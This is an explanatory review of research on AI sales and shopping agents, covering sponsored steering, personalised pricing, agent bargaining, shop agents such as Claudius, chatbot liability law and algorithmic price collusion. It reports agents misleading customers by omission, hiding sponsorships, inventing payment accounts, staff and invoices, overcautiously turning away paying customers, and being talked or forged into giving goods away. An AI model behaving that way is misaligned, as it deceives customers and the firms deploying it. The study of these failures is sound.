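The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points. This could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of about 12 points. Concealment reduced the shop's sponsored choices by a third and roughly halved detection, but readers still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as on the search page. A shop that worried about its reputation might accept fewer sponsored choices in return for less detection.

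The persuasive chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others most. The chatbots picked their own tactics, so these results don't prove which tactics worked, but they suggest that a rule against false statements would miss most of the steering.

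The harm to readers is less clear. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse or more expensive on average than the rest. Readers could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots really convinced readers. But about two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most can't have cared much which book they got. People choosing a sofa or a pension might be harder to steer. Some readers did mind the persuasion once they learned of it. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group.

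### When a sponsor pays for the dearer option

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put less pressure on models. In most of its tests, each of 23 models acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The assistant was asked to favour those airlines but was free to put the customer first. The study describes seven situations in which the sponsor's and customer's interests conflict.

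| Situation | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The sponsored product costs more and is otherwise equal | 18 of 23 recommended it more than half the time |
| The customer asks for a seller that isn't a sponsor | All sometimes brought up the sponsor, GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases |
| The agent describes both products | Grok 4.1 Fast made the sponsored one sound better 96% of the time |
| The customer might be put off by the sponsorship | The models left it unmentioned 65% of the time on average |
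| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | The models left out the price 21% of the time on average |
| The agent can do a task that a sponsor charges for | All tried to do it, but Gemini 3 Pro also promoted the sponsor 31% of the time |
| The sponsor's service would probably harm the customer | GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time |

In the first situation, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Among the newest models in the study, the rate of recommending it ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, so how customers are treated could depend heavily on which model a travel site bought. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

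The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to customers who seemed poor (49%). Fares were the same for everyone, but richer customers who followed the advice would have paid more on average. A company can therefore get something close to personalised pricing by changing its recommendations without changing its prices. One could argue that the extra cost matters less to rich customers, but in this test they would have got nothing extra for it.

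An agent shopping for a customer can also recommend more expensive options to wealthier people. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports a study by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University that ran 325,000 tests on 13 models. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor ones.

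The assistants misled by omission. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers when the assistants brought up a sponsored flight. When told to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

### Persuasion and better matching

Defenders of these agents reply that conversation also helps people find what they want. A shopper who can describe a problem in their own words and language may end up with a better product than one who scrolls through a list. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this, from randomised trials in 2023 and 2024 on a large cross-border online marketplace. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering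 no live help, while prices stayed the same. More people bought, but buyers spent about as much as before. They returned products no more often, and their ratings were no worse.

If the chatbot had mostly been pushing people into more expensive or unsuitable products, buyers would probably have spent more or returned more purchases. The marketplace's AI tools also raised sales most among newer and less active customers. Those customers have the most to learn from a helpful answer but may also be the easiest to persuade. Fang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of informing customers from the effect of persuading them.

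Tannenbaum reports a newer trial from Javo, with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Offering the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, and returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company had set beforehand. Javo had trained the agent not to invent discounts or product claims. It had also trained the agent on pairs of sales messages, to prefer messages that came before a customer moved toward buying over ones that came before a customer stalled or left. Training on these pairs rewards progress toward a sale, even when the customer would be better off buying nothing.

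Low return rates are only weak evidence that customers did well. A customer who pays for the dearer of two equal flights, and never hears about the other, has no reason to complain. When customers do complain, an agent can work against them too. The marketplace that Fang and colleagues studied used AI to help sellers contest chargebacks, in which a customer asks the bank to take back a payment. Sellers' success rate rose by 15%. Nobody measured how many of the customers who lost had been in the right. (In simulations, some agents running shops have refused refunds outright.)

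### From steering to individual prices

In all of these experiments, the agents influenced what people chose but did not set the prices. To personalise prices, a seller also has to estimate the most each customer would pay.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a conversation reveals the most a consumer will pay. They had a buyer agent shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary consumers whose limits ranged from $50 to $500. Sometimes the buyer agent received only a description of the consumer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a consultant who flies often. Sometimes it received only the limit, with strict instructions to keep it secret. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the limit.

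For every $100 increase in the consumer's limit, the estimate rose by about $100 with descriptions but only $21 with secret budgets. The estimates from descriptions were still off by $48 on average, and the student with a $50 limit was estimated at $88. Removing every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely weakened the link between limit and estimate, so the clues must have been in how the agent shopped. For example, long deliberation over a $40 difference would suggest that the consumer isn't rich.

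This probably overstates what a seller could learn about real people. The researchers assigned the spending limits to fit the characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so the seller's guesses may have reflected assumptions that both copies of the model shared about what a student would spend, which varies among real students. But the seller agent had instructions not to ask about budgets or push expensive products, and a real one might do both.

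Bargaining gives a seller another way to find the most a customer will pay. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best seller agents opened far above cost and came down gradually over several rounds. Buyers who gave in early revealed what they would pay, and they paid more than buyers who held out. A seller can therefore personalise prices without any prior data on the customer. Many agents probably don't do this well yet. *PrefBench* (2026), which simulates haggling with buyers whose limits are hidden, shows that untrained agents can be much worse at pricing than their rate of closing deals suggests.

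There appears to be no published field study of chat agents setting individual prices. The trials by Javo and by Fang and colleagues kept prices fixed, so they can't show how agents would set them. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* cites a consumer-protection expert who says that retailers want to set personalised prices with AI, but this doesn't show that they do so. Instacart's price differences were random, according to the company's account in Fortune (2025). Negotiating chatbots such as Nibble, which sold George McGowan his mattress, bargain with customers one at a time, so their owners could compare what different kinds of customer pay. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim that chat agents charge vulnerable people more for the same item is a forecast, although the experiments make it plausible.

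### Whether buyer agents can bargain back

Customers can use agents too. A buyer agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it can get quotes from ten shops while its owner does something else. If both sides use agents, the seller's advantage might disappear.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real cars, electronics and houses, each playing both buyer and seller. Stronger models got better deals in both roles, but the seller's model mattered more. With GPT-3.5, the weakest model, as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with up to 14.9 points for changing the seller's model when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. On these figures, a business gains more from upgrading its agent than a customer does.

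The buyer agents also settled sooner when they had a generous budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price. Alavi and Nozari's results suggest that an agent that knows its owner's circumstances reveals them, so a customer might do best to name a budget well below their real limit, as many people do with human salespeople.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested buyer agents with real goods. The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled with each other for a week with no human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

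Anthropic also ran three more copies of the market but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were about 13% and 12% of the price. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

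These figures partly support the idea that buyer agents can bargain back. If the two effects can be added together, a price agreed between two Opus agents would be within 25 cents of one agreed between two Haiku agents, so a customer with an agent as good as the shop's would lose almost nothing. The buyer's model mattered far more here than in Zhu and colleagues' study, possibly because the models were newer.

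A customer with a weaker agent does lose money, however, and might not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, even though participants had seen the results from all four markets and could compare them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. If people can't tell that their agent is costing them money, they have little reason to pay for a better one. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so bargaining instructions did not make up for a weaker agent either.

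Project Deal's participants were volunteers trading second-hand goods with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. A retailer would gain more from bargaining hard, and would know what thousands of earlier customers had paid. The 12% gap between two Anthropic models could therefore underestimate what a customer using a free AI agent would lose to a large company. But competition between retailers, which the project didn't test, could protect that customer, because even a weak agent can leave and buy elsewhere.

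That protection depends on the agent comparing offers well. In a simulated test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, the agents found the lowest unit price less often when their instructions were vague and looking up product details carried a cost (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*). A shop can make those details harder to reach, though it cannot control the customer's instructions.

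### When platforms and sellers learn an agent's biases

Buyer agents also have biases that sellers can learn to exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) studies what happens when a shopping platform and its sellers both exploit them. Earlier tests had found that agents favour products near the top of a page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

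Affonso built a simulated market with six sellers, one platform and one buyer agent. The agent gives each product a score of

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and is more likely to choose a product with a higher score. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32. Quality and price together put the best one only about 0.05 ahead. The first place on the page adds 1.30. If nothing else differs, the agent is therefore about three and a half times as likely to choose the worst product in first place as the best product in fourth. The customer gains the product's quality minus its price, which is 0.41 for the best product and −0.12 for the worst.

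The platform decides how much a seller's bid can raise its ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look good. Sellers decide how much to bid and how much effort to put into their descriptions. All of them learn by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, which doesn't require them to understand why a choice is profitable.

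| Who learns | Average customer gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, customers benefited. The best products had the largest margins, so their sellers could spend the most on descriptions, and the agent chose those products more often. When the platform learned too, sellers could buy the top places regardless of product quality, and the worst seller's win rate rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. Customers lost more than twice the 17.4% that adding the separate effects of seller and platform learning would predict.

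Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because it joins a platform and its sellers, firms at different levels of the market that never communicate. The name fits in that no firm has agreed to anything, but the behavior differs from the tacit collusion in pricing experiments. In this model, prices never change, no firm holds back for fear of how another will respond, and sellers' profits fall. Customers lose because they get worse products for their money.

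The size of the loss depends on Affonso's assumption that the agent gives far more weight to position than to quality and price. Tripling the weight on quality cut the extra harm caused by joint learning from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points, and replacing the agent with one that considered only quality and price cut it to 0.7. Better buyer agents could therefore remove most of this extra harm, if customers have them. But some customers will use an agent that belongs to the marketplace, such as Amazon's Rufus, and a marketplace that sells prominent positions has less reason to provide an agent that ignores position.

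## The case that the deploying firm is harmed first

An agent can lose its employer's money to a single persistent customer, whereas collusion requires several sellers and exploiting a customer requires an agent that can work out what that customer will tolerate. People who think the deploying firm will be harmed first worry most about agents that talk well enough for a business to trust them with customers but cannot tell a good offer from a ruinous one.

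Customers make the problem worse by accepting only the pricing mistakes that favor them. Suppose a product costs the shop 80 and other shops sell it for 100. An agent quotes 70 half the time and 130 the other half. Its average quote matches the usual price, but customers who know that price buy at 70 and refuse at 130, so the shop loses 10 on every sale.

An agent may also invent a refund policy, give in to someone who keeps asking for a discount, or take orders from a customer who pretends to be the boss. It can repeat any of these mistakes with thousands of customers.

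### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, acted as wholesaler and restocked the fridge for a fee. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

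The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, which other people used to lower prices it had already quoted. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

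Correcting the agent, Claudius, didn't help for long. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Agents at other machines made larger mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. By its own count, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders, so most of this loss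 was never realized. An agent running on a different model invented a team of four named people when an Andon Labs employee asked who made sure its prices were fair.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after the company added safeguards. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it the ability to always see what each item had cost and to collect payment before placing an order. It also required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Prices rose, waits grew longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. But the company changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

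One safeguard did little good. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash refused just over 100 requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a full refund costs a shop more than a discount does. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

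### Forged board papers in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees had mostly been teasing their company's product. In November 2025 Anthropic installed the shop at the Wall Street Journal, where journalists could test both versions. The reporter Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished.

The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them used more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live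 fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

The second version used a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supervised by Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet story forged a document stating that the business existed partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's employees. She added minutes of an imaginary board meeting that had suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

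Few shops have customers like these journalists, who were trying to break the agent. Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions it offers to the public. Anthropic and Andon Labs also think Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as the conversations piled up. But many people might send 140 messages for a free sofa, though hardly anyone would normally do so for a free bag of crisps. The forgery also worked on the better model, even with a supervising agent in place, because neither agent checked the papers with someone who would have known they were fake.

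### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

These shops ran on models from 2025. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models of late 2026 each invented and ran five real businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and email, and no human was supposed to help. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

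| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Their losses totalled $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. The largest loss was $503, at a business that printed funeral programmes.

Fable lost money mainly by advertising heavily. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its ads into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Astra came first by doing little. It spent little on advertising, and it read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay. Over-caution can also cost a firm money. Generosity to customers doesn't explain these results, and only Neon behaved much as this view would predict, promising customers things it did not yet have.

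Most new businesses run by people would probably also lose money in their first three days, so making a profit on the benchmark is hard, and a loss is weak evidence that an agent judges offers badly. Other results look better for the agents. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, the leading models finish with over $10,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes brisk business at a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona, although a busy café can still lose money.

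### When a promise binds the business

Andon Labs' agent could cancel its happy-hour orders, and the people who had ordered the Cybertruck and the cubes were hardly surprised. A business may not be able to cancel orders from customers who took its offer seriously. That depends largely on the law of agency, which governs when one party's promises bind another.

If the business gave its agent the power to make the offer, the agent had actual authority and the promise binds the business. When the chatbot Nibble agreed to sell a mattress for £870, it was doing what the shop had installed it to do.

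If the agent had no power to make the promise, the customer can try to show apparent authority. The customer must first show that the business itself did something to suggest that the agent had that power. The agent's own assurance is not enough. A company that puts a chatbot on its website under its own name and invites customers to arrange refunds there has probably done enough for refunds. The customer must also have relied on that impression, and a reasonable person in the same position could have done the same. If so, the business must keep the promise as though it had approved it.

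Courts developed these rules for human agents. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that they suit chatbots equally well, without any need to treat the software as a legal person. The business chooses the chatbot and can monitor it, while the customer cannot tell which of its promises the business authorised. Hinojosa is arguing for how courts should decide such cases, and the best-known decision used different reasoning.

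In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated this policy correctly.

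A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customers this care and had not taken it, and that the chatbot's statement was misleading. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, and had paid more as a result. Rivers also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

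How much a firm pays can depend on which legal rule applies. Apparent authority gives customers what the agent promised, so if a chatbot wrongly offers 80% off a £1,000 sofa, the customer gets it for £200. Negligent misrepresentation puts customers where they would have been if the agent had never made the false statement, so a customer who would never have paid full price for the sofa may get back only the deposit. In Moffatt's case both rules gave the same amount, because Rivers measured the damage as the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares.

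The decision carries limited weight. Air Canada sent an employee to argue its case, did not produce the contract terms it relied on, and gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so a better-prepared company might have won. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Lawyers in other countries still use it as a starting point, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) do for South Africa in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

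### Bargains that are too good to keep

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. A customer had spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit, and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

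This customer would probably struggle to show apparent authority. The shop put the chatbot on its website to offer help, but that does not suggest the chatbot can set any discount it likes. Someone who had to push for an hour has reason to doubt that the final offer is genuine, and the checkout's refusal should have confirmed that doubt.

English law gives the shop a further defence, because a customer cannot hold a seller to an offer whose terms he knew were a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin, which made the skins about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer accepted, but the court refused to enforce the deal because he must have realised the error, and the error is even clearer when a Cybertruck is offered for $1.

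A shop can also correct a displayed price more easily than one it has agreed with a customer. Isle of Anglesey County Council, in guidance for traders, explains that a contract requires an offer and an acceptance, and that customers cannot insist on buying something that the shop displayed by mistake. An agent that quotes a price to a customer and takes the order has done more than display a price. The firm may be bound even without a signed document. CMS, a law firm, describes a dispute over a demolition job priced at £248,000, in which the English High Court found that the parties' informal exchanges had formed a binding contract, although the contractor had never signed the formal one.

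The offers most likely to cost a firm money are therefore wrong but believable. In 2026 a chatbot at BMW Toronto offered Zack Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his used car. It had mistaken the amount he still owed on his loan for the price the dealer should pay. The dealer withdrew the offer, but Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, points out that it had looked quite reasonable. Giacomelli did not know he was dealing with software. The dealer paid the full amount after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, at a cost of about $7,000 according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*.

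| Offer | How the customer got it | Would it bind the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement refund after travel | Asked a routine question | The tribunal made the airline pay an equal sum |
| C$27,162.79 for a used BMW | Dealt with what seemed to be a person | Quite possibly |
| 80% off a large order | Pressed the chatbot for an hour | Probably not |
| A Cybertruck for $1 | Asked a vending-machine agent | Almost certainly not |

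Only the first of these reached a tribunal, so the other answers are predictions and could differ by country. The law protects firms best against their agents' most glaring errors, and much less against a slightly too generous refund rule that an agent might repeat to every caller for months. If an airline's chatbot gave 5,000 bereaved passengers the answer Moffatt received, and they all claimed the same damages, the airline would owe over C$3.2 million.

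### The same mistake in many shops

A chain of shops that uses one agent makes the same mistake in every branch. Separate companies could also make the same mistake at the same time if their agents ran on the same model. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too, which can turn an isolated fault into a failure of the whole system. When its researchers asked agents to share a computing system with limited capacity, the agents all began requesting a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

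A similar failure among sellers might begin when a customer finds a story that persuades one shop's agent to give a large discount, then posts it online. Within hours, thousands of people could be trying it on every shop whose agent uses the same model. Agents could also spread a mistaken price themselves. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents used a public board to match each other's prices to the penny. If one shop's agent mistakenly listed a £500 camera at £50 and its rivals' agents matched it, all of those shops would briefly be offering the camera for £50.

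This is an inference from experiments, since no such collapse in sales or wave of mistaken discounts is on record. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Shops also give their agents different price lists and limits, so one shop's rules may block a story that fools another shop's agent. Any shared weakness would have to be in the model itself, as it seems to have been with Claudius and Seymour Cash.

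### Limits, approvals and insurance

Defenders of these agents reply that a business does not need to trust an agent's judgment, because it can cap what the agent may give away, have a person approve anything unusual, and insure against any remaining losses. The evidence partly supports this.

Requiring a person's approval has worked where it was tried. At one of Andon Labs' machines, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to make the final purchase, so nobody ordered any. BMW Toronto now lets only its human staff make offers for customers' cars. Simple software can also work as a check, as when the British shop's checkout rejected the coupon. Customers could not argue with either kind of check, but Seymour Cash was much easier to get round because its information came from an agent that customers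 had already fooled.

However, the more offers a person has to approve, the less the firm saves by using an agent, and a tired employee may miss the believable mistakes that cost the most.

Spending limits cap only some losses. None of the businesses in Andon Labs' benchmark could lose much more than its $1,000. But a firm that limits each transaction also needs to limit the daily total, because an agent that may refund up to £50 without approval can still give away £100,000 by wrongly refunding 2,000 people. Spending limits also don't cover what an agent says. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money without making any payments itself. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes agents that each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done.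 Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but a real firm could have faced accusations of fraud.

The losses on record are small. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, the BMW dealer's mistake cost it about $7,000, and Anthropic's newsroom shop was at one point more than $1,000 in debt. A large company would barely notice such sums, and its human staff make expensive mistakes too. Firms have good reason to settle these cases quietly, so there are probably more than the public knows about, but there is no published evidence that an agent's bad offers have seriously damaged a large business. But a small shop could lose a month's profit on an £8,000 order at 80% off.

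Insurance is the least tested of these protections. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers, like courts and regulators, are making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent. Shared models would make the risk harder to insure. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance every month of a mistake that costs £10,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops claim each month, more than 20 almost never do, and an insurer can manage with reserves of a few hundred thousand pounds. If all the shops share one weakness, there is a 1% chance each month that all 1,000 claim at once, for £10 million in total, and otherwise none do. The average cost is £100,000 a month in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium and could go bankrupt in the first bad month.

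## The case that the danger is overstated

Most of the evidence that agents keep prices high without an agreement comes from artificial markets, in which near-identical programs sell to simulated customers. Sceptics mostly accept that prices in those markets were high, but they doubt that the programs were colluding or that shops with different software, data and aims would end up with similarly high prices. Some add that automated pricing brings savings that the experiments leave out. These arguments concern prices across a whole market, so they have little bearing on the harm done when one agent steers a customer to a more expensive flight.

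### High prices by mistake

A colluding seller keeps its price up because it expects rivals to punish a cut, but a program can also do so because it has never properly tested a lower price. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied simple learning programs that traded a storable good, with batteries as the example. The programs quickly made choices that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that the programs may simply have tried too few alternatives.

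Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show how a pricing program can keep missing a profitable price cut. In their model, two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 2 per unit, and customers will pay up to 10. Suppose both sellers charge 6, split the customers and earn 2 each. Either could win every customer and earn 3.90 by charging 5.90. But if a seller's program last tried 5.90 when the rival was charging less, it sold nothing. A program that learns only from prices it has actually charged would still underestimate what 5.90 earns, so it would keep charging 6. A program that also calculates after each round what every other price would have earned would immediately identify the higher profit at 5.90 and lower its price.

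Asker and his co-authors first set their programs to ignore future profit. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged settled on prices far above cost, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned drove the price down almost to cost. The threat of punishment can't explain the high prices, because later losses don't affect the choices of a program that ignores future profit.

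Better design reduced the problem of high prices in these simulations but did not remove it. Letting the programs experiment at random helped only a little. Building in the fact that customers buy less at higher prices helped much more, because a program that sold nothing at 6 could then infer that it would have sold nothing at 7 either. When the programs did take future profit into account, the ability to work out the result of every alternative lowered prices significantly, but they stayed above the competitive level.

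The best-known evidence of real strategy is the experiment in which Q-learning programs seemed to punish price cuts. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) checked it in *Artificial Collusion* by letting two such programs choose between only two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that every possible strategy could be listed. In about 43% of 1,000 simulations, both programs ended up with a strategy that rewards a high price and punishes a low one. In about 53%, the two strategies did not form an equilibrium, meaning at least one program could have done better by changing its strategy, though some of those pairs may still have charged high prices.

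The original test for punishment relied on how one program responded to a forced price cut by the other, but den Boer and colleagues show that strategies with no punishment in them can produce the same response. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the competitors had to run the same program with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would have earned more. Firms would probably have needed an ordinary cartel agreement to arrange all this.

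Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, defended it in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They replied that Asker and his co-authors had studied programs that explore mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible. In their account, whether the collusion is real depends on how much and in what way the programs explore.

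Randomness seems to matter differently when a program knows nothing about its rival and so cannot punish it. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that two identical programs of this kind always end up at outcomes that look collusive if they follow a rule with no randomness, but never do in the long run if both permanently keep a certain kind of randomness. Firms might not choose the setting that is best for buyers, though. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) lets each seller choose, before play begins, how much its program explores, and still finds collusion in equilibrium.

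Buyers pay the same whether a price is high by strategy or by mistake, but a mistake may not last as long, because it may cost the seller money and give its owner a reason to correct it. Lee's experiment contains a clear case of such a mistake. Four copies of Google's Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, and in 4 of 20 runs they stayed there, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing, although the agents' notes described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have made about sixteen times as much.

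An owner who looked at the accounts would soon stop that, but would have much less reason to interfere with a price of 1.80 that earns more than the competitive price would. It is also unclear how far the exploration argument applies to language models, which have already learned the economics that Asker's programs lacked. GPT-4 had learned that undercutting a competitor increases sales, and it still charged well above the competitive price.

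A test by the consultancy Keystone is more favourable to the sceptics. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues first checked whether each model could find the most profitable price when it was the only seller. The reasoning model o3-mini always found it, but GPT-4o found it in only a third of runs. With two sellers, o3-mini also reached the competitive price faster. This fits the idea that prices stay high because models explore other prices poorly, though the researchers ran each two-seller market only eight times.

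### When sellers differ in patience and data

Copies of one model with the same instructions and data can anticipate each other fairly well, but competing shops usually have different owners, deadlines for making a profit, and information about the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* which of these differences would break up collusion.

They began with a version of the repeated pricing game in which a rival may fail to notice a price cut. Let G be the extra profit a seller makes in the round when it cuts, L the profit it loses in every later round once its rival has noticed and retaliated, and d the probability that the rival notices. Keeping the high price pays when

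δ ≥ G ÷ (G + d × L)

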